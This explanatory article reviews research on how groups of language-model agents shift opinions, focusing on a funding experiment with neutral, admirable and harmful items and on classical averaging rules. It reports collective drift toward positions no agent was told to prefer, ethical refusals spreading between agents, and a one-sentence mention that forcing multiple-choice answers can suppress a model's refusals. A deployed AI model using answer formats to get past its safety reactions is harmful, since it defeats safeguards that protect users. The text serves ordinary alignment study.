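# How groups of language models change their minds about funding, and what the drift shows about the models

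## What does it mean for a group of language models to change its opinion?

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces words that plausibly follow it. When several copies of a model work together, the output of one copy becomes part of another's prompt. If that output contains a view on an open question, such as how much money a housing scheme should get, the group's views tend to shift, and after some rounds they may be quite far from where they started. The study of such shifts, called opinion dynamics, is older than language models, and an early mathematical model from 1956 describes people influencing one another. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) applied the field's questions to language models in an experiment on funding, and more studies followed in 2026.

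### Agents, prompts and rounds

An agent is one running copy of a language model that holds an opinion and revises it after reading other agents' opinions. All the agents in one run make up the population. Usually they are copies of the same model, with the same training and internal numbers. These copies differ only in the text of their prompts and the randomness with which each picks its words. An agent favors full funding because its prompt contains a sentence saying that it does. Cisneros-Velarde uses "opinion" as a name for the models' responses, without implying anything about belief.

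For example, in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) have 25 agents discuss a contested question, such as whether immigration should rise. Each agent's prompt assigns it a role (nurse, factory worker, retiree) and an initial belief. Twelve agents start on each side and one starts neutral. In the first round the prompt also sets the tone, so an agent with a strong position must "argue forcefully and make no concessions to the other side". Every agent writes two or three sentences of reasoning. In the second round each agent gets a new prompt containing its own previous text, the previous texts of the agents it is assigned to read, and a question about what it honestly believes now. All 25 answer at the same time, the new texts replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats until round ten. The researchers then count how many agents hold each position.

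In the funding experiment, two agents meet at random and only those two revise their opinions. Other researchers arrange these steps differently. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) pick one agent at each step and show it everyone else's opinions. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) have neighboring agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship once every part has been replaced. Each agent holds a position from 0 to 6. An agent that accepts the other's argument moves a step closer to the other's position, and one that rejects it moves a step away.

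The amount of revision in a "round" therefore differs between experiments. In Fadel and colleagues' design, each agent gets nine chances to revise over ten rounds. The funding experiment runs for 90 rounds with 18 agents, but if each round is one meeting of two agents, each agent gets only about ten chances.

Since the agents write prose, somebody also has to turn the prose into a number before there is anything to plot. Fadel and colleagues use a second model, which sees one text at a time and places it on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). On 1,473 texts it chose the same label as a human reader 61.8% of the time and came within one step 92.5% of the time, and its mistakes mostly made texts look more extreme than they were. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, take another route. They convert each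 post into a list of numbers that represents its stance, do the same for one reference text in favor and one against, and subtract the second similarity from the first:

$$z = \text{sim}(\text{post}, \text{pro}) - \text{sim}(\text{post}, \text{anti})$$

Any finding about moving opinions is partly a finding about instruments like these, and a small shift deserves some suspicion.

### Three classical rules

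The older models skip the prose. An opinion is a number from the start, and a fixed rule produces the next one. The simplest rule in wide use carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to one. Each agent's new opinion is therefore a weighted average of its own previous opinion and those of the other agents.

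In a simple example, agents A, B and C would fund an item at 0%, 50% and 100%. In each round, every agent averages the three opinions, giving half the weight to its own and a quarter to each of the other two. In the first round, A moves to ½ × 0% + ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 100% = 37.5%. B stays at 50% because the other two opinions are equally far above and below its own, and C falls to 62.5%. The second round repeats the calculation with these new opinions.

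| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 40.8 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 46.9 | 50 | 53.1 | 50 | 2.6 |

The spread shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and the three agents' opinions approach 50%. Groups that follow this rule reach agreement under fairly mild conditions, for instance when every two agents both give some weight to a common third. They agree on a weighted average of their starting opinions, in which agents more central in the network count for more, so the result always lies within the range of those starting opinions.

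People do not always agree in the end, though, and Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen built that into their version. Each agent keeps some attachment $g_i$, between 0 and 1, to the opinion it started with:

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\, x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Under this rule, agents average their opinions but stay partly attached to the ones they started with. With $g_i$ = ½ for all three agents and the same weights as before, agent A moves to 18.75% in the first round and settles at about 21%, while agent C settles at about 79%, so they move closer but never agree. Hegselmann and Krause reviewed the rule in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002) and noted that it generally leads to consensus only if all the agents with some attachment to their starting opinions agreed at the outset.

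Bounded confidence, the last of the three rules, changes who counts. An agent averages only over opinions within some distance $\varepsilon$ of its own and ignores the rest:

$$x_i(t+1) = \text{average of all } x_j(t) \text{ with } |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon$$

Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, credits two groups with independently presenting models of this kind in 2000. The rule behaves very differently from plain averaging, because a tiny change in the bound can change the outcome completely. If the three agents listen only to opinions up to 49 points from their own, none of them listens to another, and they stay at 0%, 50% and 100% forever. If the bound is 50 points, agents A and C listen to B and move to 25% and 75%. They are then close enough to listen to each other, and one round later all three are at 50%.

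Hegselmann and Krause ran the rule on 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. With a bound of 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. With 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with 0.25 they all agreed. The two camps form because agents at the edges have neighbors on one side only, so they move inward and bunch up. Agents in the thinly populated space nearby then move toward these bunches, and eventually the gap in the middle grows wider than the bound. After that, the two camps never influence each other.

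Consensus is a final state in which all agents hold the same opinion. In polarization the opinions cluster around two opposed positions, and in fragmentation they form more than two clusters. Researchers differ on what counts as consensus among language models. Fadel and colleagues reserve the term for runs in which the variance is exactly zero. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) uses it for groups whose final standard deviation averages 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves room for slight disagreement or measurement noise.

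### Moving together and moving apart

In the table above the standard deviation collapsed while the average never left 50%. Two quantities are at work, and it is easy to run them together. Drift is a change over time in the population's average opinion,

$$\bar{x}(t) - \bar{x}(0), \quad \text{where } \bar{x}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i(t)$$

and $N$ is the number of agents. Dispersion is how widely the opinions are spread around that average. The usual measure is the variance,

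$$\sigma^2(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(x_i(t)-\bar{x}(t)\big)^2$$

or its square root, the standard deviation.

The average and the spread can each change without the other. If agents at 20%, 50% and 80% each cut ten points, they end at 10%, 40% and 70%, so the average falls by ten points and the spread stays the same. Both can also change at once, even under plain averaging. Suppose that agent A in the first example ignores the others and stays at 0%, while B and C keep their old weights. The average falls from 50% to 37.5% in one round and to about 28% in the next, and in the long run all three agents end up at 0%. An observer who recorded only that the group had "reached agreement" would miss the more important fact that one agent never moved and the others moved to its position.

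Yazici and colleagues found that a group's opinions can converge much as an averaging rule predicts, yet settle on a position the rule does not predict. They ran groups of 20 agents, all copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds. In discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Groups that began with a large majority against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that began with a large majority in favor could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to move the other way, toward support. A rule that only averages starting opinions cannot explain this difference, because it does not take the topic into account. The detailed results come from one model, although the team reports seeing similar behavior in others.

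### A rule that nobody wrote down

Researchers call a pull of this kind a bias. Here the word means only that answers lean systematically in some direction, not that they are wrong or unfair, as it would in everyday speech. With funding, there is often no correct figure for judging whether the lean is a mistake. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise define an individual bias as a statistical preference for one of two equivalent options, and they add that this does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

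A bias can favor a position, such as less funding, or a way of settling differences, such as meeting in the middle. These two kinds of bias affect the group's average differently. If agents at 0% and 100% both move to the midpoint, their average stays at 50%. If the agent at 0% stays there while the other moves to the midpoint, the average drops to 25%, even though neither agent was told to prefer a low figure.

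The classical rules make such tendencies explicit. Anyone can use DeGroot's weights or the confidence bound to calculate the next round of opinions by hand. Nobody wrote a rule like that for a language model. It computes its next opinion from a set of whole texts, using billions of parameters set by training. Two agents that both favor 50% may give different reasons for it, and so affect their readers differently. Experimenters can fix part of the process, as Cau and colleagues do when they limit every move to one step, but whether an argument is accepted still depends on the model.

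Researchers therefore have to infer the rule from behavior. One way is to run many discussions, convert the texts to numbers and see which formula best reproduces how those numbers change. Probine and colleagues do this with the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules, to which they add a term for a constant pull toward some fixed opinion. Another way is to look for outcomes that a given rule cannot produce. In 21 of the 108 group discussions that Fadel and colleagues ran without any countermeasure, every agent finished at the same extreme of the scale, though the two sides had started evenly matched. Averaging should have left those groups near neutral. It could still produce this result if all the agents deferred entirely to those at one end, but the explanation would then depend entirely on the weights, which no prompt had set.

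Changes in a group's opinion matter because language models increasingly work in groups, including in finance and on social media. Some developers also use panels of models to judge other models' output, and such a panel is useful only if its members don't all shift in the same direction. Tests of a single model are a poor guide to whether they will. De Marzo and colleagues simulated populations of nine different models and found that a group can get stuck on the opposite of the position it would choose if it started evenly split. This can happen even when each member is aligned, meaning that its developers have trained it to act in line with human values.

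Flint and colleagues had pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word. They found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where there was none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents from four models had nearly identical preferences. In groups of 24, copies of Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while copies of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

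## What changes when the item is admirable or harmful?

In Cisneros-Velarde's funding experiment, 18 agents discuss how much of the available money an item should get. Each agent starts with a sentence that supports full, partial or no funding for it. Two agents at a time meet at random, read each other's current opinions and state new ones. The neutral prompts use the placeholders "Thing A" and "Thing B" for two items that compete for the money, and "REASON A" and "REASON B" for the reasons to fund them. These placeholders give agents nothing to admire or object to, so Cisneros-Velarde also ran the experiment with loaded wording replacing one placeholder at a time. Item A, whose funding the agents decide, becomes "affordable housing" or "destructive bombs". Item B, which competes for the same money, becomes "affordable public transportation" or "nasty pollution". The loaded reason for funding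 Item A is either that it is constructive and important in "our culture" or that it is destructive and devastating. For Item B, the reason is either that the culture appreciates it or that the culture disdains it. Each of the four placeholders has two loaded versions, so there are nine prompts including the all-neutral one.

The rest of the protocol stays the same, with ten starting mixes of full, partial and no funding and 20 runs of every combination. In the results below, agents answer freely and see only their own current opinion and the other agent's. "No funding" includes both explicit zeros and replies that name no amount.

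### Bombs lose their money

The table shows the average percentage of agents whose final position was no funding, for Llama 3 (a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta) and Mistral (7 billion parameters).

| Starting opinions | Llama 3: Thing A | Llama 3: housing | Llama 3: bombs | Mistral: Thing A | Mistral: housing | Mistral: bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 2.8 | 1.9 | 32.8 | 90.8 | 30.0 | 88.9 |
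| Half full, half none | 15.6 | 12.5 | 62.2 | 97.2 | 78.3 | 99.2 |
| 16 full, 1 partial, 1 none | 0.0 | 0.8 | 82.8 | 95.6 | 38.9 | 85.0 |
| 16 partial, 1 full, 1 none | 0.0 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 98.9 | 1.7 | 96.7 |
| All full | 0.0 | 0.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| All partial | 1.4 | 19.4 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 100.0 |

The contrast is sharpest in the third row, where 16 of 18 Llama 3 agents start out wanting to give Item A all the funding. The share of agents that end up wanting to give it no funding is 0% when the item is Thing A and 82.78% when it is destructive bombs.

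These shares also put a limit on the average opinion, even though many agents never state a percentage. If partial funding counts as half, the starting average is

$$\frac{16 \times 100\% + 1 \times 50\% + 1 \times 0\%}{18} \approx 92\%$$

At the end, 2.22% of agents favor full funding of bombs and 15.00% favor partial funding. Even if every partial funder wanted to give almost the whole budget, the average could not exceed about 17%, counting unstated amounts as zero. Compromise alone leaves the average unchanged, so it cannot explain that fall. Agents refusing to move from zero are also an unlikely cause. Only one agent started there, as in the runs with Thing A, where none finished at no funding, so the difference came from the words "destructive bombs".

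Cisneros-Velarde attributes the fall to a safety bias, in which an agent raises ethical or moral concerns and then cuts the funding or declines to name an amount. These agents use terms that don't appear when the item is neutral, such as "moral objection" and "ethical considerations" in Llama 3's replies and "ethical allocation" and "potential harm" in Mistral's. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), includes long excerpts from the replies. One Llama 3 agent backed full funding for bombs until the 61st meeting, when it gave a stock refusal: "I cannot provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities." At its next meeting it switched to zero and stayed there.

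Agents can also pick up the concern from one another. Another Llama 3 agent had repeated "100%" through several meetings with agents that agreed with it. At the 49th meeting it read a reply that stressed the harm bombs do and dropped to 0%, explaining that it "had not considered" this. A single objection can therefore set off many others, so the 82.78% does not mean that most agents came up with their own objection. The evidence for the ethical wording consists of example replies, with no count of how many replies contain it.

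In Llama 3's results for bombs, groups that start with near-total support for full funding end with far more agents at zero (82.8%) than groups that start evenly split (32.8%). Likewise, 73.3% end at zero when everyone starts at partial funding, but only 19.7% do when one of them starts at full funding instead and another at zero. Bargaining may explain part of this. Agents that disagree about a number can focus on calculating a compromise and ignore everything else. One agent in an evenly split group began at zero funding, rose to 47%, and later fell to about 32% and then 16%. In the replies that Cisneros-Velarde prints, it justified each figure as a midpoint and never mentioned harm. Agents that all agree have no midpoint to calculate, which perhaps leaves more room to consider what they are funding. Nobody has tested this, but a first step would be to compare how often ethical terms appear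 after agreements and after disagreements.

For Mistral, housing is a more useful comparison than Thing A, because most of its agents decline to name an amount for Thing A anyway. When 16 agents start at full funding, 38.9% end at no funding for housing, compared with 85.0% for bombs. Mistral agents that had named no amount for housing sometimes began to name one, citing an "urgent need".

Agents sometimes end at no funding even for an admirable item. When all Llama 3 agents start at partial funding for housing, 19.4% end at no funding. Some of them argued that because housing has "complex needs", its budget should stay flexible, with no fixed figure. One agent moved from 50% to 0% for this reason while still calling for flexibility in meeting those needs, and the classification puts its reply in the same category as a refusal to pay for bombs.

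### Why some support survives

When all 18 agents start at full funding for bombs, 5.56% still support it at the end in Llama 3, compared with 76.67% in Mistral. Cisneros-Velarde attributes this continued support to the equity-consensus bias, which pulls two agents toward the midpoint between their positions. If both already hold the same position, that position is the midpoint, so they stay there. The Mistral replies fit this explanation. Late in a run, one agent justified giving bombs 100% by citing the consensus between both parties and added that "Reason A still holds".

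Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because from the same unanimous start, only 7.78% of Mistral agents keep full funding for Thing A, compared with 69.17% for housing. The gap between housing and bombs is small next to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 40 and 34 points over 20 runs), so in this setting Mistral treats bombs about the same as housing. The results for Thing A may differ because housing and bombs are real things. An agent asked to fund "Thing A because of REASON A" can reasonably reply that it lacks the information to name a sum.

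Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between bombs and Thing A. The opening sentence for full funding never mentions Item B, so when all agents start there, the four combinations that change only Item B or its reason give agents the same text as the neutral combination and are in effect accidental repeats of it. In Mistral, 3% to 7% of agents in these repeats keep full funding, far below 77%. In Llama 3, 86% to 96% keep it, against 100% in the neutral runs, so differences of about ten points in that model may well be noise. Cisneros-Velarde traced some of these differences to slips, such as an agent that had always answered "Still 100%" and suddenly wrote "Still 0%".

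Mistral's support for bombs is also fragile. If one agent starts at partial funding and one at none, while the other 16 still want full funding, the share that ends at full funding drops from 76.67% to 4.17%. If all agents start at partial funding for bombs, every one of them ends at no funding. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that two agents in agreement keep their funding choice whatever the connotation. A likely reason is that the opening sentence for full funding mentions no other use for the money, while the one for partial funding mentions a competing use and leaves the amount open, so agents have more to reconsider even if they all agree.

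Llama 3 is the better example of an ethical objection breaking up an agreement. When its agents all start at full funding, they keep it in every run for Thing A and almost always for housing (98.89%), but nearly all abandon it for bombs. When the agents start evenly split three ways, 66.11% still end at partial funding for bombs, many more than the few that hold out for full funding. The agents' habit of settling at the midpoint explains this partial support quite well.

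### Smaller sums and bad reasons

Connotation changes the size of partial grants as well as the number of agents that make them. Cisneros-Velarde plotted the percentages that agents named in their final replies, and they are generally higher for housing and lower for bombs than for Thing A. In a count by category, an agent at 48% and an agent at 8% are both partial funders, so two groups with identical shares in each category can propose very different budgets. The plots leave out every reply without a percentage, which can be most of Mistral's replies.

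A harmful reason lowers funding much less than a harmful item does. When 16 of 18 Llama 3 agents start at full funding, 10.28% end at no funding if the reason for funding Thing A is that it is destructive and devastating for the culture, compared with 82.78% if the item is bombs. When all the agents start at full funding, the destructive reason leaves 13.89% there and moves 65.83% to partial funding and 20.28% to none, while the constructive reason leaves all of them at full funding. The destructive reason therefore mostly leads Llama 3 agents to reduce funding rather than end it. Mistral's results from the same unanimous start don't help compare the two reasons, because at least 97% of its agents end at no funding with either one.

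Cisneros-Velarde found no sign of the safety bias in replies about bad reasons. Some agents even cited the harm as a reason for funding. One Llama 3 agent settled on 50% partly to acknowledge Thing A's "significant negative cultural impact". At its next meeting it dropped the word "negative" and wrote of a "significant cultural impact". Mistral agents tended to assume that the money would go toward reducing the harm. The prompt encourages such readings. Its sentence for partial funding says that some funding should remain "given the negative cultural importance" of Thing A, which, taken at face value, makes harm a reason to fund it.

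### The money goes to fighting pollution

Cisneros-Velarde reports that when Item B is pollution, agents reduce Thing A's share to fund Item B, even though few people would want to spend money on pollution. The agents interpret "funding pollution" as funding the fight against it, which makes Item B an urgent cause. One Llama 3 agent gave Thing A 10–20% in order to "prioritize pollution mitigation". A Mistral agent proposed withholding all of Thing A's money until somebody had dealt with the pollution.

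The replies support this reading better than the final shares do. When Llama 3 agents start from an even split, the competing item makes a negligible difference to how many end at no funding for Thing A: 4.17% do when it competes with pollution and 2.78% when it competes with Thing B. In Mistral, the share at no funding falls from 90.83% to 59.44% when pollution replaces Thing B, because more agents name an amount. Any loss to Thing A must then show up mainly in the size of the partial grants. An admirable competitor also has a modest effect. With public transportation as Item B, 6.94% of Llama 3 agents end at no funding from an even split, far below the 32.78% for bombs as Item A.

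Cisneros-Velarde then named Item B "destructive bombs" and repeated the runs with Llama 3. The agents still treated the competitor as a problem that needed money. One wrote of "the urgency of addressing destructive bombs" and offered Thing A 20–30%. Llama 3 agents object on ethical grounds when an agent starts from the view that bombs should have all the funding because of REASON A. If the starting view is that bombs must get all the funding because of REASON B, they take it as a call to deal with a danger, even though the two opening sentences are very similar.

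The paper's explanation is that safety training makes a model attend mainly to the item in the question. Every prompt asks how much Item A should get, and none asks about Item B. The memoryless design may also matter, because each agent sees only two current opinions, and if neither mentions Item B, it is gone from that conversation. In several cases in the excerpts, "nasty pollution" drops out after a few meetings and the agents go on averaging percentages for Thing A. The weak reaction to Item B could then be due to missing text. Asking about Item B's funding, with everything else unchanged, would help test the first explanation. If attention to the question matters, ethical objections to bombs should return. Restating both items at every meeting would show how much of the weak reaction comes from forgetting.

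### Is it a clash of values?

Cisneros-Velarde explains the continued funding for bombs as a clash among alignment values. On this view, training has taught the models both to avoid harm and to seek agreement, and the two conflict when the other agent wants to fund something harmful.

The first half of this is fairly convincing, because a stock refusal in the middle of a budget discussion looks very much like a product of safety training. The second half has less support. Splitting the difference is a common way to settle a dispute over a number, and a model could have picked it up from ordinary text before any alignment training. Both models in the experiment had already gone through alignment training, so there is no version without it to compare them with. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the leanings they found on bitcoin and veganism could come from pretraining, the initial learning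 from large amounts of text, as well as from alignment. Probine and colleagues likewise warn that the constant pull in their fitted formulas may combine the model's prior leanings, the prompt, alignment, topic-specific language and the method of measuring opinions. Running the funding experiment on the pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral would test this directly, although such models follow instructions less reliably.

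A clash also requires the ethical concern and the wish for agreement to be present at the same time. Some replies contain both. Late in one run, a Llama 3 agent wrote that "a compromise is necessary" and then insisted on 0% for ethical reasons. But the agent that moved from 47% to 16% for bombs raised no ethical objection, and neither did the Mistral agents that cited consensus for 100%, so their replies show no clash. Counting how many of the replies that keep funding bombs also mention harm would show which situation is more common.

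Ambiguous wording could also explain some of the survival. "Funding for destructive bombs" could include disposing of them, just as funding pollution can mean cleaning it up. Spelling out the use of the money ("building new bombs", "removing unexploded bombs") would settle whether the ambiguity matters. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of two-agent discussions with six models, offers another approach. After each step, the researchers asked every agent to rate a statement and its negation on the same five-point scale, for example that vaccinations are necessary for public health and that they are not. They kept these questions out of the agents' later prompts so the ratings would not influence the discussion. In the funding experiment, an agent with a stable view should reject "bombs should get funding" about as firmly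 as it accepts "bombs should not get funding". If the two answers don't match, part of the apparent opinion is a reaction to the phrasing.

Each connotation of Item A has only one example, so any peculiarity of bombs counts as an effect of harmfulness. Bombs are violent, and some agents called them illegal, a response that cigarette advertising might not provoke. The neutral item has a further problem, which is that it is an empty placeholder. Cisneros-Velarde suspects that the findings will hold for other wordings but says that this needs testing, and so far the only item replaced is Item B, in Llama 3. A better design would use a dozen harmful items, a dozen admirable ones and a dozen dull but real ones, such as road signs or office chairs. If Mistral keeps full funding for office chairs as consistently as for bombs, its 76.67% has little to do with values.

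Results on other moral questions give another reason not to generalize from bombs. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models alone and in discussions of two or three agents. In dilemmas where an agent must directly harm one person to benefit others, all six rated the harm more acceptable in groups than alone. Llama 3's agents moved the other way on bombs, but the dilemmas offer a benefit in return for the harm and "REASON A" offers none. Giving the bombs an explicit benefit, such as deterring an invasion, would show whether Llama 3's agents still object.

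## How much do the starting prompt, the answer format and memory matter?

The agents that discussed bombs and housing answered in their own words. Cisneros-Velarde also ran every combination of wording and starting mix with a multiple-choice question, then repeated both the open-ended and multiple-choice versions with agents that could see some of their own earlier opinions. Even with the same model and item, these changes affect the results from some starting mixes as much as replacing Thing A with bombs does.

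### Three statements to choose from

In the multiple-choice version, an agent picks its new opinion from the same three sentences used as starting opinions. Option (a) backs full funding, (b) partial funding and (c) no funding. The next agent it meets reads only the chosen sentence.

Ten starting mixes and nine wordings make 90 combinations, of which 63 begin with some disagreement. Cisneros-Velarde found that all 18 agents ended at partial funding in all 20 runs for 52 of these 63 combinations with Llama 3 (82.54%) and 61 with Mistral (96.83%). In the other 27 combinations, all agents start with the same opinion. Llama 3's agents kept it in all 27 and Mistral's in 25.

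The count is strict because a combination fails if there is even one stray agent among the 360 in its 20 runs. Llama 3 fails this way with all-neutral wording when 16 of the 18 agents start at full funding. Partial funding has to spread through chance meetings, which should take about 50 of the 90 rounds on average, so an occasional straggler is not surprising.

The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 agents that end at no funding for bombs.

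| Starting opinions | Free answer | Free answer, memory | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 32.8 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Half full, half none | 62.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| 16 full, 1 partial, 1 none | 82.8 | 67.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 none, 1 full, 1 partial | 97.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| All full | 92.2 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All partial | 73.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

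When agents answer multiple-choice questions and have no memory, a group in which 16 of 18 initially want to give bombs no funding ends up unanimously in favor of giving them some. If all 18 start at full funding, they all stay there, compared with 5.6% of agents when they answer freely.

### How one answer can decide the result

Both models ran at temperature zero, meaning they always picked the most likely next word, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In multiple choice without memory, the prompt depends only on the agent's own opinion and the other agent's. Each opinion is one of three sentences, so each wording has only nine possible prompts, and the rest of a run depends on which agents happen to meet.

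Llama 3's results for a destructive reason to fund Thing A show how much this matters. They account for six of its 11 failures. When half the agents start at partial funding and half at none, the group stays split exactly in half in every run. Cisneros-Velarde does not list the individual answers, but three rules fit the final shares:

- When full funding meets partial funding, the full funder moves to partial and the other agent stays.
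- When full funding meets no funding, both agents move to partial.
- When partial funding meets no funding, neither agent moves.

Suppose that $n$ agents start at no funding and $m$ agents start anywhere other than full funding. The first full funder to meet one of those $m$ agents is equally likely to meet any of them, so each agent at no funding has a $1/m$ chance of moving to partial. The full funder then joins the $m$ agents, and the next one faces $m+1$. Once no full funders remain, the expected number of agents at no funding is

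$$n \times \frac{m-1}{m} \times \frac{m}{m+1} \times \dots \times \frac{16}{17} = \frac{n(m-1)}{17}$$

When a third of the agents start with each opinion, $n$ is 6 and $m$ is 12, which gives 3.9 agents, or 21.6%. The same calculation applies to the other starting mixes.

| Starting opinions | No funding, by the rules (%) | No funding, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Half partial, half none | 50.0 | 50.0 |
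| Half full, half none | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| Half full, half partial | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 full, 1 partial, 1 none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 16 partial, 1 full, 1 none | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 16 none, 1 full, 1 partial | 83.7 | 83.6 |

If the third rule changes so that an agent choosing no funding switches to partial funding after meeting a partial funder, every agent eventually chooses partial funding. The same happens with most other wordings, including bombs. So whether 18 agents agree or split permanently can depend on the answer to a single prompt. Twenty runs average out the luck of who meets whom, but they don't test whether a small change in the prompt would change that answer.

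In free answers, agents keep writing new sentences, so they rarely face exactly the same prompt twice. This alone would produce more varied outcomes.

### Why a menu might remove objections

Some of the diversity lost under the menu came from agents avoiding a choice. In free answers, most of Mistral's agents decline to name an amount for Thing A, which the menu doesn't allow. The menu also hides differences in the size of partial grants. When Llama 3's agents start from an even split and answer freely on Thing A, 96.9% already end at partial funding, so the 100% under the menu is a smaller change than it looks.

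A menu of answers may also hide indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating a preference, and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. An agent with no clear view on Thing A may well pick partial funding because it is the closest option to "depends".

None of the answers on the menu includes an ethical objection. An agent can reject bombs by choosing (c), but the reason in that answer is that Thing B must get all the money. Agents read only these fixed sentences, so they also can't pick up an ethical objection from one another, as some did when they could answer freely.

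That can't be the full explanation, though, because agents that already held (c) left it for (b). The format itself may weaken the safety reaction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports something similar in single models, which can answer harmful multiple-choice questions that they would refuse in open form.

Agents that choose from a list do not always converge. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debaters ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the setting. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reviews several comparisons of forced and free answers outside group discussions. It finds that the format often changes the answers, but that the direction of the change differs between studies.

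The other options available to the agents can matter too. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents running on Mistral Large tried to agree on a color. They succeeded in 28 of 30 games, but in only 13 of 30 when they could also send private messages. This is only a loose parallel to the funding experiment, because the extra option was an action and not an opinion. A closer test would add a fourth statement to the funding experiment that refuses the money on ethical grounds.

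### The order of the options

Partial funding is always option (b), so a preference for the middle option in the list would look the same as a preference for compromise. Agents don't choose (b) automatically, since unanimous groups stay at (a) or (c), but a mild preference for the middle option could still sway agents when they meet others who disagree.

The best evidence from groups comes from *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 agents exchanged messages over eight rounds. For mathematics problems, the researchers randomly labelled the correct answer A or B. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B drifted toward one label whichever answer it stood for. The share choosing the other label fell from 39% to 16%, a shift large enough that it could easily be mistaken for persuasion.

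The order of options matters less in most single models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied the order while a user pressed a model to change its answer, and found mostly small effects. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which shifted by up to 23.3 percentage points toward the last option in yes/no questions, and by up to 15.8 points toward the first when restating its answer openly. A fixed order can therefore favor different positions in different answer formats, even within one model.

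Shuffling the options is an easy way to control for their position. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) randomized the order of "Yes" and "No" at every decision and still found that moving an agent from yes to no took a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes. Position alone therefore can't explain that asymmetry. Shuffling the options in the funding experiment would show whether (b) wins because of its content.

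### Seeing one's own past

In the memory version, each prompt also lists the agent's own two previous opinions, newest first, but not what other agents told it earlier. An agent with enough history reads three of its own texts and one from the agent it is meeting. The prompt printed in the paper leaves out the other agent's text, but the agents almost certainly saw it. Multiple-choice groups that start with 16 of 18 agents at full funding still all end at partial funding, which could hardly happen if the agents didn't read one another's texts.

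Memory helps agents keep their opinions in free answers. When 16 of 18 Llama 3 agents start at full funding, adding memory raises the share that ends there from 6.7% to 28.1% for Thing A, from 14.4% to 40.8% for housing and from 2.2% to 12.5% for bombs. The effect is larger in some unanimous groups. When all agents start at full funding for Thing A because it is destructive, 13.9% keep that opinion without memory and 88.1% keep it with memory.

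Cisneros-Velarde's explanation is that an agent with memory tries to stay consistent with what it said before, as well as reconciling its current opinion with the other agent's, so a sudden ethical concern is less likely to overturn its position. Some replies refer explicitly to earlier opinions when justifying the new amount.

If memory makes agents hold on to what they said earlier, they should keep answers of zero as well as answers of full funding, and for Thing A they often do. When half of Llama 3's agents start at full funding and half at none, adding memory raises the share that ends at none from 15.6% to 27.8%. The weaker safety bias for bombs may then be a side effect of this tendency, though ethical concerns still appear in the replies.

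That doesn't fully explain Mistral's results. When the agents start evenly split on Thing A, adding memory lowers the share at no funding from 90.8% to 56.1% and raises the share at partial funding from 8.3% to 43.9%. Only a third of the agents began at partial funding, so some must have moved there and stayed, whereas without memory they would have stopped naming an amount.

Experiments on single models support the basic effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they could not. In the funding experiment, even agents without memory see their current opinion, so memory adds to an existing reminder.

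However, consistency could be little more than repetition. In four of the nine wordings, Llama 3 groups that have memory and start unanimously at partial funding end without naming any percentage. Their replies use phrases such as "measured funding", which comes from the starting sentence.

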